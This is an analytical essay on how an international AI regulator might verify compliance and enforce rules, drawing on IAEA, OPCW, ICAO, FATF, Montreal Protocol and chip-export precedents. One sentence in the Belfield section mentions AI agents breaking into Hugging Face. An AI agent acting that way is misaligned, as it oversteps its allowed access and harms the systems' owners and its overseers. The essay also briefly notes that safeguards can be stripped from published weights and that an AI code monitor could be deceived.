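Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. To show that it keeps this promise, each accepts "safeguards", the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. According to the IAEA, they work roughly as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
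2. Plant operators record all arrivals, departures and losses, and the state sends the IAEA regular accounts.
3. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's accounts, then check the stock itself and take samples.
4. Cameras and tamper-proof seals cover the time between visits.

Small measurement errors add up in a large plant, so inspectors can't account for every gram. The IAEA therefore works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

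IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and covered over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", the places in a plant through which nuclear material should pass.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the earlier inspectors had visited.

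The earlier inspectors' job was to check what Iraq had declared, and they had made no mistake in their accounts. They had no routine right to enter other buildings. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden site.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites, and on related research and equipment exports. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere, which can reveal enrichment because it leaves traces that are hard to clean up.

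The protocol is optional. At the end of 2024, 137 states had it in force and 47 had only the basic agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Even with wide access, the IAEA can't quickly rule out undeclared material. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material because it was still checking for undeclared material, Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports.

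The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are not obliged to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, according to the Arms Control Association. The most important difference from AI is probably that the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI regulator would have to begin with the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for inspecting the leading powers, though extensive on-site inspection began only with a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

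### When a state stops cooperating

If a state does not resolve the inspectors' doubts, the IAEA's 35-member board can declare it in breach and refer it to the Security Council. The IAEA can impose almost no penalties itself.

Iran shows how slow this can be. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. They later returned to some sites that the attacks had not hit, but since February 2026 they have inspected only the Bushehr power plant. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When Grossi, the IAEA's director, addressed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against the meeting's agenda, as Yeni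 Şafak reports. They could not block the meeting, but each could veto sanctions. By November, inspectors had been unable to trace Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months.

Iran, Russia and China replied in November that inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats against Iran had ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, but AI inspections would raise a similar problem, because a government that declares its data centres also gives its rivals a list of targets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by some American strategists to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening the AI infrastructure of whoever gets ahead. Satellites can find the largest data centres anyway, so governments would probably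 worry more about declaring smaller and military ones.

### How the OPCW inspects private factories

The OPCW's inspections are closer to what an AI regulator would need, because they cover private companies that make ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all its members, including the United States, Russia and China. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their risk and their usefulness in industry. States declare the plants that make or use more than certain amounts of these chemicals, along with many other chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons.

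Before the pandemic, the OPCW's inspectors made about 240 visits a year to such plants. Chemicals in Schedule 2 are dangerous but have some commercial uses. A plant that handles them gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to four days. Most other commercial plants get five days' notice, and the visit can last no more than one day. Officials from the plant's own country accompany the inspectors.

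Chemical companies had helped work out these procedures. In the late 1980s, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, companies in several countries let officials rehearse inspections at working plants. The rehearsals showed which records inspectors needed to see and how a company could protect its recipes and customer lists. Large manufacturers later supported the treaty, partly because they didn't want to be associated with poison gas or face trade restrictions.

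By contrast, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield (2024) recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Negotiations over inspections collapsed in 2001, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The industry's opposition made agreement harder, though the US government also had its own doubts.

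The OPCW protects trade secrets in several ways. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave the organisation. A plant can let them read a sensitive document without giving them a copy. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, which reveals only whether a sample contains a chemical relevant to the treaty.

The OPCW also reserves some influence for the countries with the most at stake. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on its executive council go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Companies have no votes, but the governments that host them usually sit on the council.

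#### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, though it can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever used this right, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government that wrongly accused another would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return. A government considering a challenge may also expect obstruction. The American law implementing the convention, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty allows no refusal.

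This matters because routine chemical inspections have the same weakness that routine nuclear inspections had in Iraq. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified its destruction. Inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

An AI regulator should therefore be able to inspect a site without one government first accusing another. Its director could be allowed to order short-notice inspections and choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

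### What would AI inspectors count?

Nothing in AI corresponds exactly to enriched uranium, but there are five plausible candidates.

| What to count | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Uranium | Few companies can make them, and each chip could have a number | They emit no radiation and have many harmless uses |
| Large data centres | Enrichment plants | They use a lot of power and give off heat | Developers can divide work among several sites |
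| Training runs | Enrichment | Many new abilities first appear here | Most of the evidence belongs to the developer |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Weapons-grade material | A thief needs little else to run the model | Copies are cheap and leave the original in place |
| Research staff | Weapons scientists | There are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide | Monitoring people is intrusive, and AI may take over their work |

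Chips are the best starting point. Belfield points out that many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies each, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a register of chips would have gaps from the start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 American prosecutors had uncovered a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

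A "significant quantity" of chips is also hard to define. Training a frontier model takes many thousands, but research takes far fewer. Scher cites a 2025 study that found developers could have created about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) or their equivalent.

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors check a random sample to see whether each is where it should be. If 1,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one of them. If only eight are missing, inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips for the same chance. Inspectors could realistically detect the diversion of enough chips for a large training run, but not of the few needed for a small experiment.

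Model weights are the most dangerous item on the list and the hardest to track. Once a developer publishes them, no inspector can get them back, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Inspectors could still check how well a company guards its unpublished weights. For the regulator's main task, it makes sense for it to count chips and large data centres and use those figures to check whether a developer has declared all its large training runs.

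### What is ready, and what is not

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss undisclosed progress by chip companies or intelligence agencies.

Inspectors can already make some basic checks by visiting data centres, reading cloud companies' billing records and measuring electricity use. Software has also distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Its accuracy against a determined cheat is unknown, and no published study shows how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

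Building a chip register and confirming each chip's location would take more engineering but no scientific breakthrough. To confirm a location, a trusted server can send the chip a request and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The necessary network would cost under $1 million over several years, by one estimate.

Meters built into chips to record how much computing the chips have done, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, would be far more useful to a treaty body, but both still need research. For features built into chips, the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work started in early 2027, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. The paper roughly forecasts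 that chip production may spread to more countries between 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to install meters. The most doubtful idea is a chip that would start a large training run only after several governments had approved it, and nobody has built a prototype.

These devices can be useful even if someone can break them, as long as inspectors can tell. IAEA seals work this way, and the paper suggests the same standard for chips. A state might defeat the protection on a few chips, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving evidence.

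#### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

Scher considers the harder problem of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, and lists 28 measures that might help. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Governments could introduce some of the measures quickly, such as interviews with researchers and secure channels for whistleblowers. A reward scheme could follow that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. AI companies could also have permanent inspectors on site, as American nuclear plants have had since 1978.

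He also proposes that an AI system read a company's code and alert inspectors only if it finds a violation. This resembles the OPCW's blinded instruments, and companies might accept it for the same reason. But inspectors would need to know that the company had shown the system all its code, and that nobody had tricked it.

Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and AI could make it worse. A secret project today needs skilled people, and one of them may reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research without human help, a secret project will need little more than chips, and whistleblowers will become less useful.

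A regulator that only requires testing and reporting has an easier job, because it deals mostly with known companies that want to sell their models. It could check, for example, that the model a company released is the one that passed the tests. Testers would compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and an inspector at the data centre would compare it with the hash of the copy in use. The developer would have to declare every variant it runs, and the inspector would have to be sure of seeing the real servers, but neither requires a new kind of chip.

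### Belfield's International AI Agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made one of the more detailed proposals for an "IAEA for AI". His International AI Agency would set standards, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, and a separate agreement on chips would give states a reason to join.

He expected the agency to grow in five phases:

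1. National AI safety institutes test the new generation of models.
2. The institutes develop shared methods and exchange information.
3. Governments turn those methods into common safeguards at international summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
5. Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres.

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institutes have tested many models since then, but their cooperation still depends on the American government, as Britain's temporary loss of early access showed. Belfield thought the most likely outcome was an agency of American allies without China, but even that now looks less certain.

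The IAEA's compulsory inspections check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. He describes the agency as checking that nuclear plants are safe, but it does safety reviews only when a state invites it. An AI agency would need to do both jobs. Counting OpenAI's chips would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were already inside a known company.

### Three objections to an "IAEA for AI"

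#### Governments don't agree about the danger

Critics say states could create the IAEA in 1957 because everyone understood what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence about each model.

He is right that complete agreement isn't necessary, but he expects too much of the evidence. In 1946 nobody doubted the destructive power of nuclear weapons, yet the United States failed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet government thought the plan would preserve America's lead, and the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other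 countries getting the bomb.

Even if tests convinced the US and Chinese governments that a model was dangerous, each might still refuse to admit the other's inspectors. The critics are right to expect difficulty, though the main obstacle is the governments' rivalry rather than scientific doubt.

#### Software is intangible

Although a model is a file that inspectors can't weigh or detect at a border, Belfield argues that making a frontier model is a very physical process. He projected that if trends at the time continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

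This is his strongest reply, at least for large training runs by known companies. It is much weaker for what happens before and after training, because small experiments need few chips and a finished model can spread without any. Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*. Frontier models are far larger, and it isn't clear whether the method can catch up.

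#### The IAEA itself has failed

Belfield replies that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting breaches.

The IAEA's record depends on what one expects of it. Its inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. They did better in North Korea, where their samples contradicted the country's first declaration in 1992. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council, but it still left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iran, the IAEA measured the enriched uranium accurately until June 2025, so the amount it can no longer verify is at least known.

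The IAEA has therefore been fairly good at checking what states declare and, since 1997, much better than before at looking for what they hide, but it has been unable to stop a determined government. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons since the NPT came into force, which counts in the agency's favour, though alliances and the cost of a bomb also explain some of this. This history offers little support for expecting an AI agency to prevent a powerful state from developing a dangerous model, and more for expecting it to warn other governments in time for them to act.

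Time is also a problem. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its model agreement for full inspections until about 13 years after it was founded. An AI agency on the same schedule would still be drafting its rules in 2040.

### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Besides the three objections above, they mention that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

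Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and it shows mistakes to avoid, such as offering a rival a deal that locks in one's own lead. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international ownership of nuclear technology in the 1940s.

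The first two uses are convincing. The third is less so, because the boldest nuclear proposals failed and could just as easily be read as a reason for modesty. Hatz also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who think the comparison is a waste of time were unlikely to qualify. Her review therefore can't show how widely experts accept the comparison.

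Some of the works she covers are more hopeful about inspection. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms treaties, if governments prepare the methods in advance and concentrate on chips.

### Rehearsing before there is a treaty

The chemical industry's trial inspections are probably the easiest part of this history to copy. They require only a willing company and its government's consent, not a treaty or a new kind of chip. It would be better to hold trial visits to data centres early, rather than in the final phase as Belfield proposes, because they would show which rules inspectors can check.

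Two allied governments could start with a trial inspection of one American data centre. The company would declare its chips and the past month's training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of racks, compare the declared work with electricity records, and interview some staff. To test whether the inspectors can detect cheating, the company could secretly remove some chips or leave one training run out of its declaration, and tell only a referee. A second team could then check the inspectors' notes for trade secrets.

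The trial should be repeated in another country with inspectors from outside the alliance, since rules tested only among allies may not work between rivals. The first few trials could use an older model, so that a leak would do the company little harm.

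## How could it make states and companies comply?

Aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering all have international bodies that examine states and leave national regulators to police companies. These bodies can't fine anyone, so they rely on other governments, ports and banks to act on their findings.

### Aviation: limits on airlines from badly regulated countries

ICAO's council adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. A state that finds a standard impracticable can decline it, but must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. It then risks other members refusing to recognise its licences and aircraft certificates, because ICAO's founding treaty requires them to do so only if these meet the minimum standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that China repeats that condition in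 its own aviation law.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well its members regulate safety. Auditors check whether a state has adequate aviation laws, competent inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing faults. If a state can't properly oversee its airlines or airports, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". It also helps states improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the concern was resolved.

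The United States also runs its own check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards, without examining individual airlines. If the authority fails, that country's airlines generally can't start new services to the United States, and those already flying there can't expand. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not regain its rating until September 2023. In the meantime, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not, which gave the Mexican airlines a strong reason to lobby their government to meet the standards.

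An AI regulator could leave the same kind of decision to its members, who can act faster than an international council. But if the United States ran the only assessment that mattered, other countries would in practice be following American rules. Trager and colleagues would let leading states run their own checks on AI, though they admit that demanding access to individual foreign companies could make the international certificate less valuable.

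### Shipping: inspection in port

A ship is subject to the safety rules of the country where its owner registers it, and owners can choose almost any country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. Registries earn fees from shipowners, so they have a reason to be lenient. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) can do little about the problems its audits find.

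Port inspections make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors can board a foreign ship, check its certificates, equipment and crew, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious fault. Since 1982 European maritime authorities have shared their inspection results, and they now inspect ships more often if other ships under the same flag have a poor record. Under the main IMO conventions, ports must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one.

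A country could similarly test a foreign AI model before letting local companies use it. But this would be harder to enforce than inspecting ships as they enter a harbour, because people can reach a model on a foreign server or download a published one. The country would have to put legal duties on cloud providers, app stores and large business customers, and some users would still get round them. Checks on arrival would also come too late for an accident during training or testing abroad.

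### Money laundering: peer evaluation and the grey list

FATF has 40 recommendations on how states should fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries visit a state and judge whether its laws follow the recommendations. They also assess how well the state's system achieves 11 outcomes in practice. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the experts' report.

FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its public "grey list", and the country agrees to fix the problems by set deadlines. Members update the list three times a year. In October 2026 they removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco after visits to check their progress, and warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The more serious blacklist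 contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Grey-listing does not legally restrict any transaction. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, which doesn't require extra checks on every customer with links to a grey-listed country. The European Commission keeps a separate list of high-risk countries that face increased scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Money laundering*. But a bank may decide that customers in a grey-listed country are no longer worth the cost of checking, and foreign investors may treat the grey list as a simple guide to risk.

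#### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). The paper used quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 to compare the foreign capital entering a country around the time of its listing with the amount entering at other times.

Many other things move capital, such as American interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, too many for an ordinary regression. They chose among them with lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find those that predicted listing. Both sets then went into a regression of this form:

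capital inflow = α × listed + controls + country's usual level + error

Here "listed" equals 1 from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and 0 otherwise, so α measures the change associated with a listing. Across 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed, α was −7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval −10.5% to −4.6%). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

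The size of the estimate depends on the period chosen around the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8%. A longer period may pick up unrelated events, while a shorter one may miss investors who react early or late. Observations around a listing made up only 0.7% of the data. Several earlier studies had found small effects or none. The regression controls for differences between countries that stay the same over time, but a recent decline in a country's governance could cause both a listing and a loss of investment.

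Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a smaller effect. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, with a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of listing. Countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after FATF removed them from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what investors had already done in anticipation, so their lower figures are probably the safer guide to the effect of the listing itself, though the full effect could be larger.

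Neither paper measured whether listing reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but a country can pass a law without enforcing it.

#### Who pays most

Critics say that grey-listing hurts weak states most, and there is good evidence for this. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that the world's least developed countries had received low ratings on 84% of the outcomes assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these countries may want to comply but lack investigators and prosecutors, and losing foreign capital makes it harder to pay for them.

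FATF has accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 it gave the poorest countries a lower priority for listing unless they posed a significant risk, and in October 2026 it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity. But no G7 country has ever been on the grey list. The United States avoided it even after a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for its ability to find out who really owns a company. FATF has adopted a new report on the United States and plans to publish it in December 2026.

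An AI regulator could avoid much of this unfairness by assessing only states that host frontier developers or very large data centres. A country that merely uses AI should not lose access because it has no AI inspectors of its own.

### Certifying a state's regulation of AI

Trager and colleagues base their plan on these three bodies. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, a method they call jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

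1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI. These might require a licence for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator. A small state can ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.
3. The organisation checks that the state has the right laws and can enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
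4. Certified states refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones, or other goods whose supply chains use AI from those states.
5. They can also stop exporting advanced chips and models to uncertified states.
6. After a transition period, a state has to have these trade limits in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step is optional, but it deals with a common problem in enforcing treaties. Punishing another country is expensive, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan, a government that failed to punish would put its own certificate at risk.

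Leaving inspections to national regulators also protects trade secrets, since foreign officials would see a regulator's records rather than a developer's code. But the organisation would know less about each company. A national regulator that was friendly to its country's only large developer could carry out weak inspections even under excellent laws.

The organisation would also need a way to decide who gets a certificate. An IPS Journal opinion piece by a former OECD chief of staff describes a useful rule from the OECD's anti-bribery convention. Members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it alone. They also accept different national laws if the results are comparable, which would help countries with different legal systems meet the same AI standard.

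The ban on goods made with uncertified AI is probably the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a particular model to design a car part. Trade law is also a problem. Trager and colleagues think WTO rules would allow the trade limits, because states may restrict trade to protect safety or national security if they don't discriminate arbitrarily. They say these exceptions can "arguably" cover how a product was made, not just the product itself, but that is disputed. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since 2019, so governments might worry more about retaliation than about losing a case.

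Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield would concentrate on chips, through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT rule that forbids members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states without IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the standards of his proposed International AI Agency. A state that lost its approval could regain it by complying again.

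The agreement could begin with the few places that dominate the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By one estimate that Belfield cites, only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so most electronics companies would notice no difference. A state that lost access could keep using the chips it had, but chips go out of date quickly, so its developers would gradually fall behind. Belfield thinks supplier states would want the agreement to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with weak rules as tax havens attract companies with low taxes.

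Belfield would start by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owner. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would be enough for a basic register. Sellers would then have to document each transfer, and random audits would check the records. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded owner would be responsible. Belfield would next build security features into the chips, and only then make sales depend on how a state regulates AI. It would be better to impose that condition earlier, because suppliers can refuse a sale without any new hardware and the most useful chip features are still years away.

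Belfield expects three main objections. Buyers would have a reason to smuggle chips, make their own or develop methods that need fewer of them. Countries like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division between those that control the technology and those that must ask for it, as some countries resent the NPT. China might see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get those controls relaxed.

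That is a fair reply if the United States reserves chips for states that regulate AI well, but the US government may prefer to sell them for other reasons. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. A country that can buy chips on such terms has less reason to accept inspectors.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

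The Montreal Protocol has limited trade with non-members for more than thirty years, which makes it the closest precedent for both plans. From 1990 its members had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries either. They later banned imports of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosols.

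The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with these chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Goods made with AI would probably be even harder to identify, because they carry no chemical trace. An AI agreement should therefore restrict trade in models, AI services and chips, but not in other goods.

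Two other provisions are worth copying. The protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so outsiders faced the loss of a large market from the start. It also allowed trade with a non-member that could show it was following the rules. An AI agreement would need a similar exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but can't join most treaties.

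Observers often cite the threat of trade limits as one reason South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. But other conditions were favourable too. Industry was developing substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, a fund helped poorer countries to switch, and the United States supported the treaty. By contrast, an AI developer that gives up a frontier model has no obvious substitute to sell.

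### A developer refuses inspection

Suppose a country with an annual GDP of $400 billion hosts one frontier developer. The developer earns $2 billion a year, $1.5 billion of it abroad. The country buys $3 billion of advanced chips a year, and $1 billion of that goes to the developer. The national regulator asks to inspect the developer's largest data centre, and the developer refuses.

If the regulator then withdraws the developer's licence, the company bears the cost and other countries need do nothing. But suppose the government protects the company because it also works for the army. The outcome depends on the mechanism:

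| Mechanism | What happens | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style limits | The country fails an audit, and the main markets stop its AI companies from expanding there | All the country's AI exporters, including those that allowed inspection |
| Port-style inspection | Each market demands its own test and excludes the model if the developer refuses | The developer, which could lose up to $1.5 billion a year, and its foreign customers |
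| Grey list | The body names the country and sets deadlines, while investors decide how to react | Possibly the whole economy |
| Jurisdictional certification | The country loses its certificate, and members stop buying its AI and selling it chips | All its AI exporters and chip buyers, and their foreign partners |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Suppliers stop selling it advanced chips | The developer, the universities and businesses that buy the other $2 billion of chips, and the suppliers |

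If an AI grey list had the effect that Lagarda and Verastegui found for FATF's, the country would lose between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion of foreign capital a quarter. The developer's total sales are only $0.5 billion a quarter, so most of the loss would fall on people who had nothing to do with the refusal. The loss might also be much smaller, because banks avoid grey-listed countries partly to avoid being fined for handling criminal money, and a badly inspected data centre doesn't expose them to that risk.

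The chip ban would take effect slowly, since the developer could keep training on the chips it already has. Exclusion from foreign markets would hurt it sooner. But no trade measure would get inspectors into the data centre, and a developer with enough government money could do without foreign sales. The body could also report the country to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA did with Iran, but a permanent member could veto any sanctions.

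It makes sense to penalise the developer before the country. Members could exclude the developer's products after 30 days and withdraw the country's certificate only if the government was still protecting the developer after six months. Universities and hospitals could still be allowed to buy small numbers of chips. This would keep more of the burden on the company that refused to comply and give the government time to change its mind.

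### When the state controls the market or the chips

All of this would be much harder if the developer were American. Suppose its annual sales are $60 billion, with half in the United States and $20 billion in countries willing to exclude it. Losing a third of its sales would hurt the company, but businesses in those countries would lose one of the best models available, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs or by restricting other American technology.

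The chip agreement would be weaker still, because Nvidia is an American company. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying the chips and equipment that Nvidia and its customers need, but it is hard to imagine them cutting off the United States over an inspection. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, and chipmakers everywhere use American technology.

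Trager and colleagues recognise that if one major market left their system, others might follow. Members would have to choose between trading with that market and keeping their own certificates, and they might weaken the rules to avoid the choice.

International tax policy has had a similar problem. In 2021 the OECD brokered an agreement on a 15% minimum tax for large companies. To deal with countries that would not cooperate, it let other countries collect the tax if a company's home country didn't. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to office in January 2025, according to IPS Journal. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that used the rule against American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt those companies, so the rule failed against the United States.

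China is less exposed than a smaller country because it has a huge home market and is building its own chip industry. Export controls have already cut off its access to many of the best foreign chips, so threatening to withhold them would achieve little. Offering to restore access might achieve more, but only the United States and its allies could make that offer.

Smaller powers could put some pressure on the United States or China by jointly restricting access to their markets, but each of these two would comply mainly because it wanted the other to do the same. Trade limits are therefore most useful for stopping developers from moving to a smaller country with looser rules.

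### Leaving the agreement

A government could also leave the agreement legally. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a treaty should allow for this. He imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In this scenario, members have no technical means of stopping one another from exceeding the limit, so a great power complies mainly to protect its reputation.

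He compares the exit terms of several earlier treaties, including these:

| Treaty | When a member may leave | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | After extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, although many states don't recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | After extraordinary events of the same kind | 6 months | The United States in 2002 |
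| Washington Naval Treaty | From the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, whose notice in 1934 ended the treaty for everyone |
| Paris Agreement | After 3 years | 1 year | The United States, twice |
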